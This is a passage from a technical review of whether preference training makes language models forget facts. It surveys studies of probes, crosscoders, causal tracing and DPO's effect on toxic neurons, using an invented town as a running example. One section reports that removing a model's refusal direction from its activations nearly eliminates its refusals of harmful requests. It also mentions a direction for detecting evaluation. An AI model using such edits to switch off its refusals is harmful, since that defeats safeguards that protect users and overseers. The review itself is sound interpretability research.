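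Chen and colleagues found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tested it on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. SFT used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO. In the table, gains are on the trained task and losses are averaged over the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

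| Model | Task in training | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
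| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

KL divergence was a weaker guide here. Its correlation with the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27 percent of the variation. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues pooled tasks whose KL divergences were on very different scales. When they trained the one-billion-parameter Llama model on its own correct answers, the KL divergence was 39 for MMLU and 797 for Countdown, but the loss on other tasks was larger for MMLU. They also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Even within a single task, the larger divergence sometimes went with the smaller loss.

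Both studies attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself writes during training. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Models trained with SFT also forgot much less when they wrote new training answers at the start of every pass through the data.

The rewards in both studies came from checkable answers, so the results may not fully apply to human preferences. They suggest that RLHF with PPO, which samples from the current model, should do less damage than SFT on answers written by others. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that most of the fall in truthfulness came at the SFT stage. DPO on a fixed dataset lacks that protection. In the nearest test, Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, to train a model on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers to science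 questions. The model forgot roughly as much as it did with SFT.

On-policy data doesn't always prevent forgetting either. Lin and colleagues' OpenLLaMA model learned from its own best answers and still showed an alignment tax. The answers a reward model scores highest may be far from what the model originally wrote. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the new target was far enough away.

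The same simulation illustrates, on a small scale, the effect of a capacity limit. The "model" was a bell curve centred on old knowledge, and training had to move probability toward a new task. With only one curve, covering 90 percent of the new target reduced overlap with the old one by 64 percentage points under an SFT-like loss and by 70 under a loss like that of reinforcement learning. With a second curve free to move, the SFT-like loss reduced overlap by 12 points, and the reinforcement-learning-like loss kept the old knowledge largely intact. The language models in the table behaved more like the second case, since GRPO improved them on a new task with almost no decline on the others. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether capacity limits, interference between representations or something else explains the link between KL divergence and forgetting.

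### When DPO resembles a shift in one direction

Preference training might need very little of a layer's room if it mostly moves the activations in one direction. The argument for this starts at the end of the network, where the final activations *h* give each possible next token *y* a score, e_y · h. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

log π(y|x) = e_y · h(x) − log Σ_k exp(e_k · h(x)).

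The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when DPO compares two of them. As Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out, the gap between a preferred token y⁺ and a rejected token y⁻ is then linear in the activations:

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h(x) · v, with v = e_y⁺ − e_y⁻.

The most direct way to widen the gap is to move *h* along *v*. If each year were a single token, favouring 1871 over 1843 in the Tarnholt example would mean changing this product by ln 5, or 1.6. If roughly the same direction *d* worked for every training example, the effect of DPO would be

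h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + αd,

where α is the size of the shift. That would use one direction out of perhaps 4,096 and would not remove any feature.

A fixed shift at the last layer multiplies the odds of 1871 against 1843 by the same factor for every town. With a factor of 5, the model's preferred date for Tarnholt changes from 1843 to 1871, but for a town where the base model favoured 1843 by 99 to 1, the model would still give the right date about 95 percent of the time. It would lose the correct answers it was unsure of and keep the rest, though its weights would still store all the facts.

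The approximation has several limits. The direction *v* depends on the two tokens, so using one direction for all examples requires a further assumption, which Jafari and colleagues take from earlier work. For whole answers, the equation is exact only at the first token where they differ, because after that each answer has different preceding text and so different activations. The approximation also assumes a small change, but Yuan's rejected answers became about a million times less probable per token.

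*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) extends the idea to all layers by proving that one step of preference learning is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to each layer's activations. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO, without the logistic function or the reference model. It also assumes that the training step changes the activations directly, whereas real training changes the weights, and the resulting change in activations varies with the prompt.

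Jafari and colleagues tested how well a single direction describes the change that preference training makes in a model's activations. They used the DPO loss to train small adapters that steer a model toward a requested concept, then compared the average shift in activations with a direction calculated from contrasting examples. Over 150 concepts and six models, the two agreed best for broad changes such as switching the language or the output format. They agreed less for changes in how the model develops or frames an argument, which depend more on the context.

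## What traces reallocation would leave inside a model

If preference training had taken capacity from facts about Tarnholt, the features that represent the town would take up less of a layer than before, and features for rewarded behaviour would take up more. Readout failure and output reweighting would leave different traces.

| Measurement after tuning | Reallocation | Readout failure | Output reweighting |
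|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for facts | Falls in every layer | Holds in the middle layers, falls later | Holds up to the last layer |
| Allocated capacity of factual features | Falls, while features for rewarded behaviour gain | Holds, though directions may change | Holds |
| Features found only in the base model | Many, including features for facts | Few for facts | Few for facts |
| Light retraining or prompting | Restores only the facts in the retraining data | Retraining on some facts restores others | A new prompt or repeated sampling is often enough |
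| Larger model, same training text | Loses less, because it has more room | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Rare and common facts | Rare facts go first | Facts that share a route fail together | Facts the base model was unsure of change first |

The last row separates the explanations poorly, because a model's confidence is usually low on facts that its training text rarely mentions. Retraining is more informative if researchers retrain on some of the missing facts and test the others. Training on Tarnholt's date would add it even to a model that had never been trained on it before. If the date comes back after retraining only on other towns, it was still stored in the model.

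### Full models and worn-down ones

The prediction about size has some experimental support. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned small transformers on Spanish with a KL penalty that limited changes to their predictions on earlier text. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, although the penalty made more difference than size did.

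They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. The penalty prevented almost all of the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. This released model evidently had room for a new language, though the tests are too broad to show whether it kept its rarest facts.

A model can also lose a representation when nothing is competing for the space. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules, so there were no new rules to learn. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own writing, but their ability to interpret those rules in a prompt faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

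Random noise in the updates caused the slow loss. With the Adam optimizer, a steady push moves a weight by about η*t* after *t* steps at learning rate η, while pushes in random directions move it by about η√*t*. Moving a weight a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η with a steady push and 1/η² with random ones. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the model take three times as long to stop using the rules and nine times as long to lose them. The measured curves fitted both predictions.

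Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model pre-trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French before step 100, and its representation of French deteriorated after that. The model recovered French immediately when they put it back into the training data early on, but relearned it much less well when they did so later. Failed probes and poor relearning can thus come from drift alone. Reallocation also requires some other feature to have gained the capacity that the facts lost.

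The opposite mistake is to assume that facts a model fails to recall have been erased. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people. The model's recall of facts it already knew collapsed, then recovered as it learned the new ones, although the old facts never reappeared in training. In smaller models, they traced the collapse to a shift that moved the activations for all the old facts in the same direction. In OLMo, removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the old facts were therefore still in the model when a recall test would have suggested a severe loss. The repair did not reverse a slower erosion of individual facts.

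### How feature vectors lose capacity

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, come closest to measuring reallocation directly. They describe further training as rotating a feature's vector, which changes its direction, and scaling it, which changes its length.

Rotating one feature's vector toward another's increases their overlap and lowers the capacity allocated to both. Scaling a vector matters only for features that already overlap. Shrinking Tarnholt's vector would give capacity to the other towns, the reverse of what happened when its length doubled. Masip and colleagues call such shrinking "fading".

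Either change can also disrupt the readout. A later layer extracts a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with a readout vector. If the feature's vector rotates and the readout vector doesn't, the layer picks up the wrong signal, but further training can rotate the readout vector to match. Lost capacity is harder to repair. Once Tarnholt's vector lies close to another town's, any readout that responds strongly to one also responds to the other, and if the two vectors coincide, no later layer can distinguish the towns. If the vectors overlap without coinciding, a ReLU can still separate some features that rarely occur together.

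To find out when features are at risk, Masip and colleagues analysed a small model that reads its output directly from a sum of feature vectors. When it trains on a new task, the vector φᵢ of feature *i* changes on average by

Δφᵢ = η (βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ sᵢⱼ) w,

where *w* is the new task's readout vector and γⱼ is its dot product with φⱼ. The term βᵢ is the average product of feature *i*'s activation and the correct output, and sᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations of features *i* and *j*, both measured on the new data.

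In the best case, the new data never activate the feature, so βᵢ and every sᵢⱼ are zero and the vector doesn't change. On this account, preference prompts that never involve Tarnholt don't change its feature, unless the optimizer uses weight decay, which shrinks even unused vectors. The worst case in the theory is a feature that is active in both tasks but points to opposite answers.

The experiments gave a slightly different worst case. Masip and colleagues trained the model, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, on five tasks in sequence, and scored forgetting from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Forgetting was almost zero when the tasks had separate features. When tasks shared all their features, it was 0.21 if the features played the same role in each, 0.33 if they played opposite roles, and 0.36 if the old features were active but irrelevant to the new task. Nothing in the new task keeps an irrelevant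 feature's vector in place. Many factual features could be active but irrelevant during preference training, because a prompt about a town activates them even when they don't affect which answer labelers prefer.

Part of this forgetting was a failure to read out information the model still held. When half the features were shared and largely irrelevant to the new task, the model's own forgetting was 0.26, while a linear probe's was 0.12. When all features were shared in opposite roles, the probe still lost 0.16 even though the features had gained capacity, because the new task had rearranged them so that the old combination was harder to extract. Allocated capacity alone is therefore an unreliable measure of what a model has forgotten.

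Adding layers made the damage worse, and some forgetting then appeared even between tasks with separate features. A deep network uses the same weights to compute many features, so an update for one feature can disturb another, even if the new data never activate it. Tarnholt's feature would therefore be more likely to be damaged in a real language model than in the best case.

### The vision transformer

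Masip and colleagues then applied their measurements to a six-layer vision transformer. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as five successive tasks of two classes each, with a separate output for each task. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for several models, to follow each task's five most important features through the later stages.

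As accuracy on the old tasks fell, their feature vectors became shorter, while the overlap between them hardly changed. To test whether misaligned readouts caused the drop, the researchers built new readouts from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but made little difference to the others, so they concluded that the shortening was the main cause. In a second run, where all tasks shared one set of outputs, the vectors shrank less and overlap seemed to matter more. Two earlier layers gained allocated capacity during training, but the last layer did not.

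The evidence for fading is tentative. The rebuilt readouts used the crosscoder's approximate directions, and errors in those directions could also explain why the readouts failed. The crosscoder's dictionary had only 192 features for 128 dimensions. Even a feature whose vector has shrunk is still readable if little else overlaps with it.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, illustrate this in image classifiers. They fitted a linear map from the activations after a new task back to the activations before it. Many features that had seemed deleted reappeared, and under one training method on one dataset almost all did. These results are compatible with fading, because such a map can amplify a faded feature as well as rotate a feature back. Recovery became less complete as the classifiers learned more tasks. Filus and colleagues count a feature as lost only if the map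 fails to restore it and a classifier trained to detect it has an F1 score of zero, which is a very lenient standard for survival.

Applying this work to preference-tuned language models would require features for individual facts, including rare ones, and so a far larger dictionary. Researchers would have to measure the length and overlap of those features' vectors immediately before and after preference training, and check whether any capacity the factual features lost had gone to features for rewarded behaviour. They would also need to measure the link between a town and its date, and to rule out artefacts of the crosscoder, which can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

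The run with shared outputs is the closer parallel to a language model, which predicts every token through the same output layer. For shared outputs, Masip and colleagues show that under the usual next-token loss, the pressure on an old answer is proportional to the probability the model gives it on the new data. A year like 1843, which the model would rarely predict while answering preference prompts, should therefore be under very little pressure. DPO uses a different loss, so the result would have to be derived again for DPO.

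### What probes can miss

Probes are simpler than crosscoders, and researchers have long used them to look for forgotten knowledge. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), image classifiers lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on their first task after learning a second. New linear classifiers, trained as probes on the activations of two of the three networks, came within about one percentage point of the original accuracy. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting as the accuracy of a probe fitted before the new training minus the accuracy of one fitted afterwards.

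However, a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving each word a fixed random label and training probes to predict it, which a probe can only do by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8. The difference, which they call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike the real task, in which a word's label can vary, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

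Founding dates are nearly as arbitrary as random labels. A probe trained on the pair Tarnholt and 1843 can memorize it, so researchers have to fit the probe on some towns and test it on others. As a control, they can shuffle the dates among the training towns.

Even on new towns, a probe might predict a plausible date from cues in the name. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in image classifiers. A probe recognised one class of pictures 98 percent of the time in the original network and 45 percent of the time in a network that had never trained on that class. The right baseline for a lost fact is therefore the probe's score on a model trained without that fact, which can be well above zero.

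Probes can also find information that the model hardly uses, as in Tigges and colleagues' sentiment experiment. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed a property from the activations of the language model BERT and observed how its predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property. Testing a claim about readout requires an intervention like this, or one that puts the base model's activations into the tuned model and checks whether it gives the right date again.

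Decoding the right answer from a model that answers wrongly doesn't establish a readout failure either, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Adapted to Tarnholt, their counterexample is a model that always gives 1871 a score of 0, and gives 1843 a score of −1 when 1843 is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers 1871, but the right date can be decoded from its scores, so this is output reweighting. To distinguish readout failure from output reweighting, researchers can fit one decoder to the final activations and another to the output scores. If the decoder fitted to the activations does better, information may have been lost between the activations and the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no detectable difference between the decoders on 193 errors by Pythia-1.4B in a task of matching names to labels given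 in the prompt.

A failed probe is just as ambiguous. The model may hold the fact in a form that a linear probe can't read, or hold it in its weights without retrieving it for that prompt. A probe fitted to one model may also fail on another because the direction it reads has rotated. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the direction for whether a prompt looks like a test had a cosine similarity of 0.72 between the base version of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model and its tuned versions. Among the versions after SFT, DPO and reasoning training, the similarity was at least 0.998. Researchers should therefore apply the old probe unchanged and also fit a new one, because the fact has moved if only the new one works.

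### Isolating the preference stage

The comparison should start from the checkpoint immediately before preference training, because comparing a base model with a finished assistant also includes the effects of SFT. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with models' own judgements of whether people or AI systems had written a set of German texts. Post-training made the models' answers less sensitive to the difference on average, and in the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change occurred during SFT. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) lists Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 as models with public checkpoints for every stage.

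Public checkpoints don't show what the same amount of other training would have done. To find out, researchers would train two copies of the SFT checkpoint, one on preference data and the other for just as long on neutral data. The learning rate, batch size and optimizer have to match, because the drift that Luo and colleagues measured depends on them. Suppose a probe recovers 70 percent of the test dates at the start, 61 percent after preference training and 63 percent after neutral training. Then only two of the nine lost points are attributable to the preference data.

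Choosing neutral data is difficult. Ordinary pre-training text would train the model on the facts again, so the control would retain them too well. Altaf swapped half the preference labels at random, which keeps the answers and loss function the same but removes any consistent preference. The model can still memorize the random labels, though, so this control may use as much storage as the real training. A second control could train on text that the current model has just written about subjects outside the test. Such text pushes the weights in no particular direction on average, so this control would mostly measure drift.

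Researchers would also need to test several checkpoints from each run, because *Olmo 3* reports that performance peaks at different amounts of preference data for different tasks. They should also compare the copies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence predicts forgetting.

If the preference-tuned copy does lose more facts, the next step is to locate the damage. Laubrock did this by stitching the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and by patching activations from one checkpoint into another at chosen positions in the prompt. The stitching results linked the worse authorship judgements to weights in the early layers, but probes could still tell the two kinds of text apart, so damage in early layers doesn't necessarily mean that information has been erased.

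Another run could test whether the model was short of capacity by adding a penalty like Marek and colleagues' to the preference training. If the model earned the same reward and kept its facts, it had room for both, so a shortage of capacity could not have forced the original loss of facts.

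## Base and tuned models compared from the inside

Published comparisons of base and tuned models show which internal structures survive tuning, but they don't match that controlled design, mostly because they compare a base model with a finished assistant.

### Tracing a statement through the layers

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their Instruct versions and with versions that had gone through SFT alone. Their main tool was causal tracing, which looks for places in the network where swapping activations changes the answer. Each prompt contained four labelled examples, then a statement for the model to judge as TRUE or FALSE. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the subject, such as Paris being in France and Seattle being in France.

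The researchers ran the model on the true statement and saved its activations at every layer and token. Then they ran it on the false statement, but replaced the activations at one layer *l* and one token *i* with the saved ones. They scored each replacement as

M(i, l) = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)],

which is high if the swap leads the model to call the false statement true. Doing this for every layer and token gives a grid of scores, which they averaged over all pairs of the same kind. To compare models, they divided the range between a grid's lowest and highest scores into 20 equal steps, set the lower ten to zero, and gave the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1.

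In both base and tuned models, swaps mattered at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the grids of base Llama and Llama Instruct ranged from about 0.98 to 0.998, and the SFT version matched the base model just as closely. The Mistral models gave similar figures except on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation between the base and SFT versions was −0.08. The SFT model did badly on that set, giving TRUE an average probability of 78 percent on false statements, so almost any swap seems to work and the method can't locate anything.

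Du and colleagues conclude that tuning hardly changes where a model stores facts. The high correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because most cells of a grid are zero in both models, which raises the correlation. At single locations, the Llama grids differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grids show where information about a statement passes through the activations, which is only indirect evidence of where the weights store it. In the lowest layer, for instance, replacing the activations for "Seattle" with those for "Paris" amounts to changing the word in the prompt.

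More important for capacity, the rescaling removes any overall difference in strength. If tuning had halved every score in the grid, the rescaled grid would look the same. A link between a town and its date could lose much of its capacity without moving to another layer. Matching locations therefore rule out a large reorganisation of the network, but not a loss of capacity.

The statements were also easy. The researchers kept only cities whose names take three tokens, in countries whose names take one, so that all prompts of one kind would line up token by token. This favours well-known countries. The researchers also added facts extracted from the SFT data, but these were no more obscure, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that F. Scott Fitzgerald wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A model could lose Tarnholt's founding date and thousands of equally rare facts without any change in these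 grids.

### Moving activations from one model to the other

Du and colleagues also swapped activations between models. When they put activations from the base model's run on a true statement into the tuned model's run on the false one, the tuned model nearly always changed its answer to TRUE. Swaps in the other direction often failed.

The successful swaps are evidence against a readout failure, at least for common facts, because the tuned model's later layers could still use the base model's version of the information. The failed swaps are harder to interpret. The researchers take these as a sign that tuning develops new representations of knowledge alongside the old ones. New representations would need some capacity, though the experiment doesn't measure how much. But the tuned model may instead hold the same information at a different scale or in a slightly different direction, which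 the base model's later layers weren't trained to use. A linear map between the two models, like the one Filus and colleagues fitted between stages of an image classifier, could test this explanation.

### Truth, refusal and confidence

The researchers next compared directions for truth in general across the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama. They found these directions by subtracting average activations, as Tigges and colleagues had done for sentiment, and the directions were very similar. They then used each direction as a probe, computing it on five sets of statements and testing it on a sixth.

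| Statements in the test | Base model's probe on base (%) | Base model's probe on SFT (%) | Base model's probe on Instruct (%) | Instruct model's own probe on Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 85.3 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 95.2 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 95.6 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
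| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Assorted scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 82.5 |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe did. On four of the six sets, it did better on the Instruct model than on the base model, by nearly 15 points on the cities set. If anything, the truth of these statements was easier to read from the model after tuning. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction flipped the Instruct model's verdicts as effectively as its own direction did.

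This is good evidence that tuning keeps a general distinction between true and false. But that distinction takes up a single direction, so a model could keep it while losing many individual facts. The test also gives the model the answer, so it is weak evidence about recall.

The direction that represents refusal did change between the base and Instruct models. Du and colleagues computed this direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Removing the Instruct model's own direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to 1 percent, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95 percent. Adding its own direction to its activations for harmless requests made the Instruct model refuse all of them, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 percent.

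This result is a useful check because it shows that comparing directions can detect a change that tuning has made. However, the contrast between refusal and truth may be slightly overstated. The researchers chose the best token position for each model separately, using the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last token in the Instruct model, and this difference could explain part of the mismatch between the refusal directions.

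They also tested whether entropy neurons explain why the tuned models' confidence differs from the base models'. These neurons, in the last layer, have large weights but barely affect which token ranks first, and mostly sharpen or flatten the probabilities. The researchers picked out ten in each model, and at least eight were the same before and after tuning, with nearly identical weights. They conclude that entropy neurons don't explain the change in confidence. However, they compared only weights, and the same neurons could fire more or less strongly in a tuned model.

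None of these comparisons isolates preference training. The SFT version of Llama comes from the Tülu 3 project, which trained Meta's base model on its own data, while Meta's Instruct model went through Meta's own stages. The SFT model is therefore not an intermediate stage between the base and Instruct models, and the differences between it and the Instruct model can't show what preference training did. A comparison with Tülu 3's own DPO checkpoint could have shown this.

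### Sorting features with a crosscoder

Causal tracing and probes require researchers to decide in advance which facts to look for. A crosscoder, which Masip and colleagues used on a vision transformer, finds features without such a list. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations.

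A crosscoder reads the activations *h* of both models on the same text and rebuilds them from one list of features:

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base,  h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + b_chat.

The strength fⱼ of feature *j* is the same for both models, but each model has its own vector *d* for the feature and its own constant *b*. If only the chat model has a use for the feature, its vector in the base model should shrink to nothing. The relative length of the two vectors is therefore a simple way to sort features:

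Δⱼ = ½ · [1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)].

Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

The original kind of crosscoder keeps the number of active features low by adding the penalty fⱼ · (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖) to the training loss. This penalty produces two artefacts. The first, which the researchers call complete shrinkage, affects features that are strong in the chat model and weak in the base model. The penalty for keeping such a feature's base vector outweighs the improvement in reconstructing the base model, so training sets that vector to zero and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

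The second artefact, latent decoupling, splits one feature in two. Suppose both models represent Tarnholt with a vector of length 1. A shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when it is fully active. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together have a penalty of 1 each, so their total is also 2. Since the shared version has no lower penalty, a crosscoder may learn the split version, which makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one Tarnholt feature and added another when nothing has changed. The researchers found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose vectors pointed in almost the same direction, although many of these pairs fired mostly on different texts.

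To find the false cases, they scaled each feature that looked chat-only to best match each model's activations, then divided the base model's scaling factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Of these 3,176 features, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6.

A different training method, BatchTopK, avoids most of the problem. It fixes the average number of active features per token, here at 100, instead of penalizing length, so splitting a feature in two uses two of those places instead of one. The table shows how many of the 73,728 features each method put in each class.

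| Class | Crosscoder with length penalty | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| None of these | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Only one of the 134 remaining chat-only features had a ratio above 0.6. Many of these features are easy to interpret. Some respond to particular reasons for refusing a request, and others to false claims by the user, questions about the model's feelings, or a requested length. About 40 percent fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a turn. One would expect training on conversations to produce features like these, and the small number, 134 out of 73,728, suggests that it required few new ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected count was 97.

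These features also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the upper layers of the chat model, then added back either the upper or the lower half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ. Near the start of an answer, the upper half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's usual output, measured by KL divergence, while the lower half closed 6 percent. Over whole answers, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did, so the feature counts leave out much of what tuning changed.

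### Features that only the base model has

New features in the chat model may only have filled spare capacity. If fine-tuning had displaced existing features, some of the base model's features would be missing from the chat model. The fall in base-only features from 1,437 to 5 is therefore more relevant to the claim than the fall in chat-only features.

If tuning had wiped out much of what Gemma's middle layer represents, more than five base-only features should have turned up. But the low count doesn't show that the chat model has kept its facts. Minder and colleagues studied the chat-only features closely but left the base-only ones relatively unexplored, and they don't describe what the five represent.

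Features can also lose a lot of capacity without being classed as base-only. Under the formula for Δ, a feature counts as base-only only if its vector in the chat model is at most a fifth as long as in the base model. A feature that has lost a fifth of its length still counts as shared. One that has lost half has a Δ of 0.25 and, like thousands of others, falls into none of the three classes. The kind of fading that Masip and colleagues reported could well go unclassified in this way. The chat model's activations are also larger overall, which shifts the whole distribution of Δ toward the chat end and would partly hide fading.

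BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared features over those exclusive to one model. Suppose a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, and a base-only feature reduces it by 1.0 in the base model. If the budget has room for only one, BatchTopK selects the shared feature, even though the other matters more to the base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, confirmed this bias on artificial data where the right answer was known. Their crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, and small dictionaries missed more of the exclusive concepts.

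Their remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In the artificial data, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false ones. Such a crosscoder might find features lost between a base model and its tuned version that BatchTopK misses. Researchers couldn't use it to count lost features directly, because they set the number of reserved places before training. They would have to check each base-only candidate individually, for example by testing whether a linear map can carry it over to the tuned model. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran this kind of check on models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, but not on a base model and its tuned version.

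The greatest obstacle is that the facts in question are so rare. The crosscoders were trained on about 100 million tokens of web text. If Tarnholt appears 36 times in 15 trillion tokens, the chance that it appears in a sample of 100 million is about 1 in 4,000. A dictionary can't contain a feature for a town that isn't in its training text. Even frequent facts may not get features of their own. When Minder and colleagues used BatchTopK to compare a chat model with a version trained further on medical text, they found no features exclusive to the medical model. Perhaps the chat model already had all the medical features it needed. But if extensive training on medical facts can leave no exclusive features, the loss of some facts might leave none either.

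According to Du and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues showed in 2024 that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model can also reconstruct the activations of its tuned version. This suggests that most of the large features survive tuning. But this older finding has similar limits, because losing features that rarely fire would barely change the average error.

### DPO and toxic text

Some studies isolate DPO, but they examine unwanted behaviour rather than facts. Toxic language is a useful test because the training pairs penalize it directly, so if preference training erases anything, it should erase toxic language.

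The output of a multi-layer perceptron is a sum over its neurons,

Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is a fixed vector that neuron *i* contributes and mᵢ is how strongly the neuron fires. Some of these vectors promote swear words and insults. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, proposed that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place and makes small changes elsewhere that keep the corresponding neurons from firing strongly. The model stops producing toxic text but remains able to.

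In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model with DPO on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, then set selected neurons in the original model to their average activation after DPO. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons, about half of which moved toward toxicity.

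Adjusting every neuron that had moved away from toxicity reproduced 85 percent of DPO's toxicity reduction in Llama, 94 percent in Gemma, and more than all of it in the other two models. The correction applies to the original account's explanation of how DPO bypasses the toxic vectors. The results support the account's other claim, that the vectors themselves hardly change. Their cosine similarity before and after DPO was 0.99 in all four models.

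Those vectors belong to the part of the network where researchers have mostly located facts, so their stability is evidence against large-scale overwriting, though it doesn't prove that every fact is intact. A cosine similarity of 0.99 still allows an angle of about 8 degrees, with a perpendicular component of about 14 percent of the vector's length. Small shifts in thousands of neurons were enough to change the model's tone, and in principle they could also change its answer from 1843 to 1871 if the two dates had nearly equal probability.

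DPO did make Llama worse at predicting ordinary text. Its log perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 1.94 to 2.69, which means the probability it typically gave each token fell by about half. The word overlap between its output and the original Wikipedia sentences barely fell, from 0.225 to 0.221. When Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity by adjusting neurons instead, perplexity stayed at 1.94 but the overlap dropped to 0.207. Neither measure separates facts from wording, and the prompts for the DPO pairs came from the same Wikipedia collection, so the higher perplexity may reflect a change in how the model continues such text.

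### Checkpoints before and after DPO

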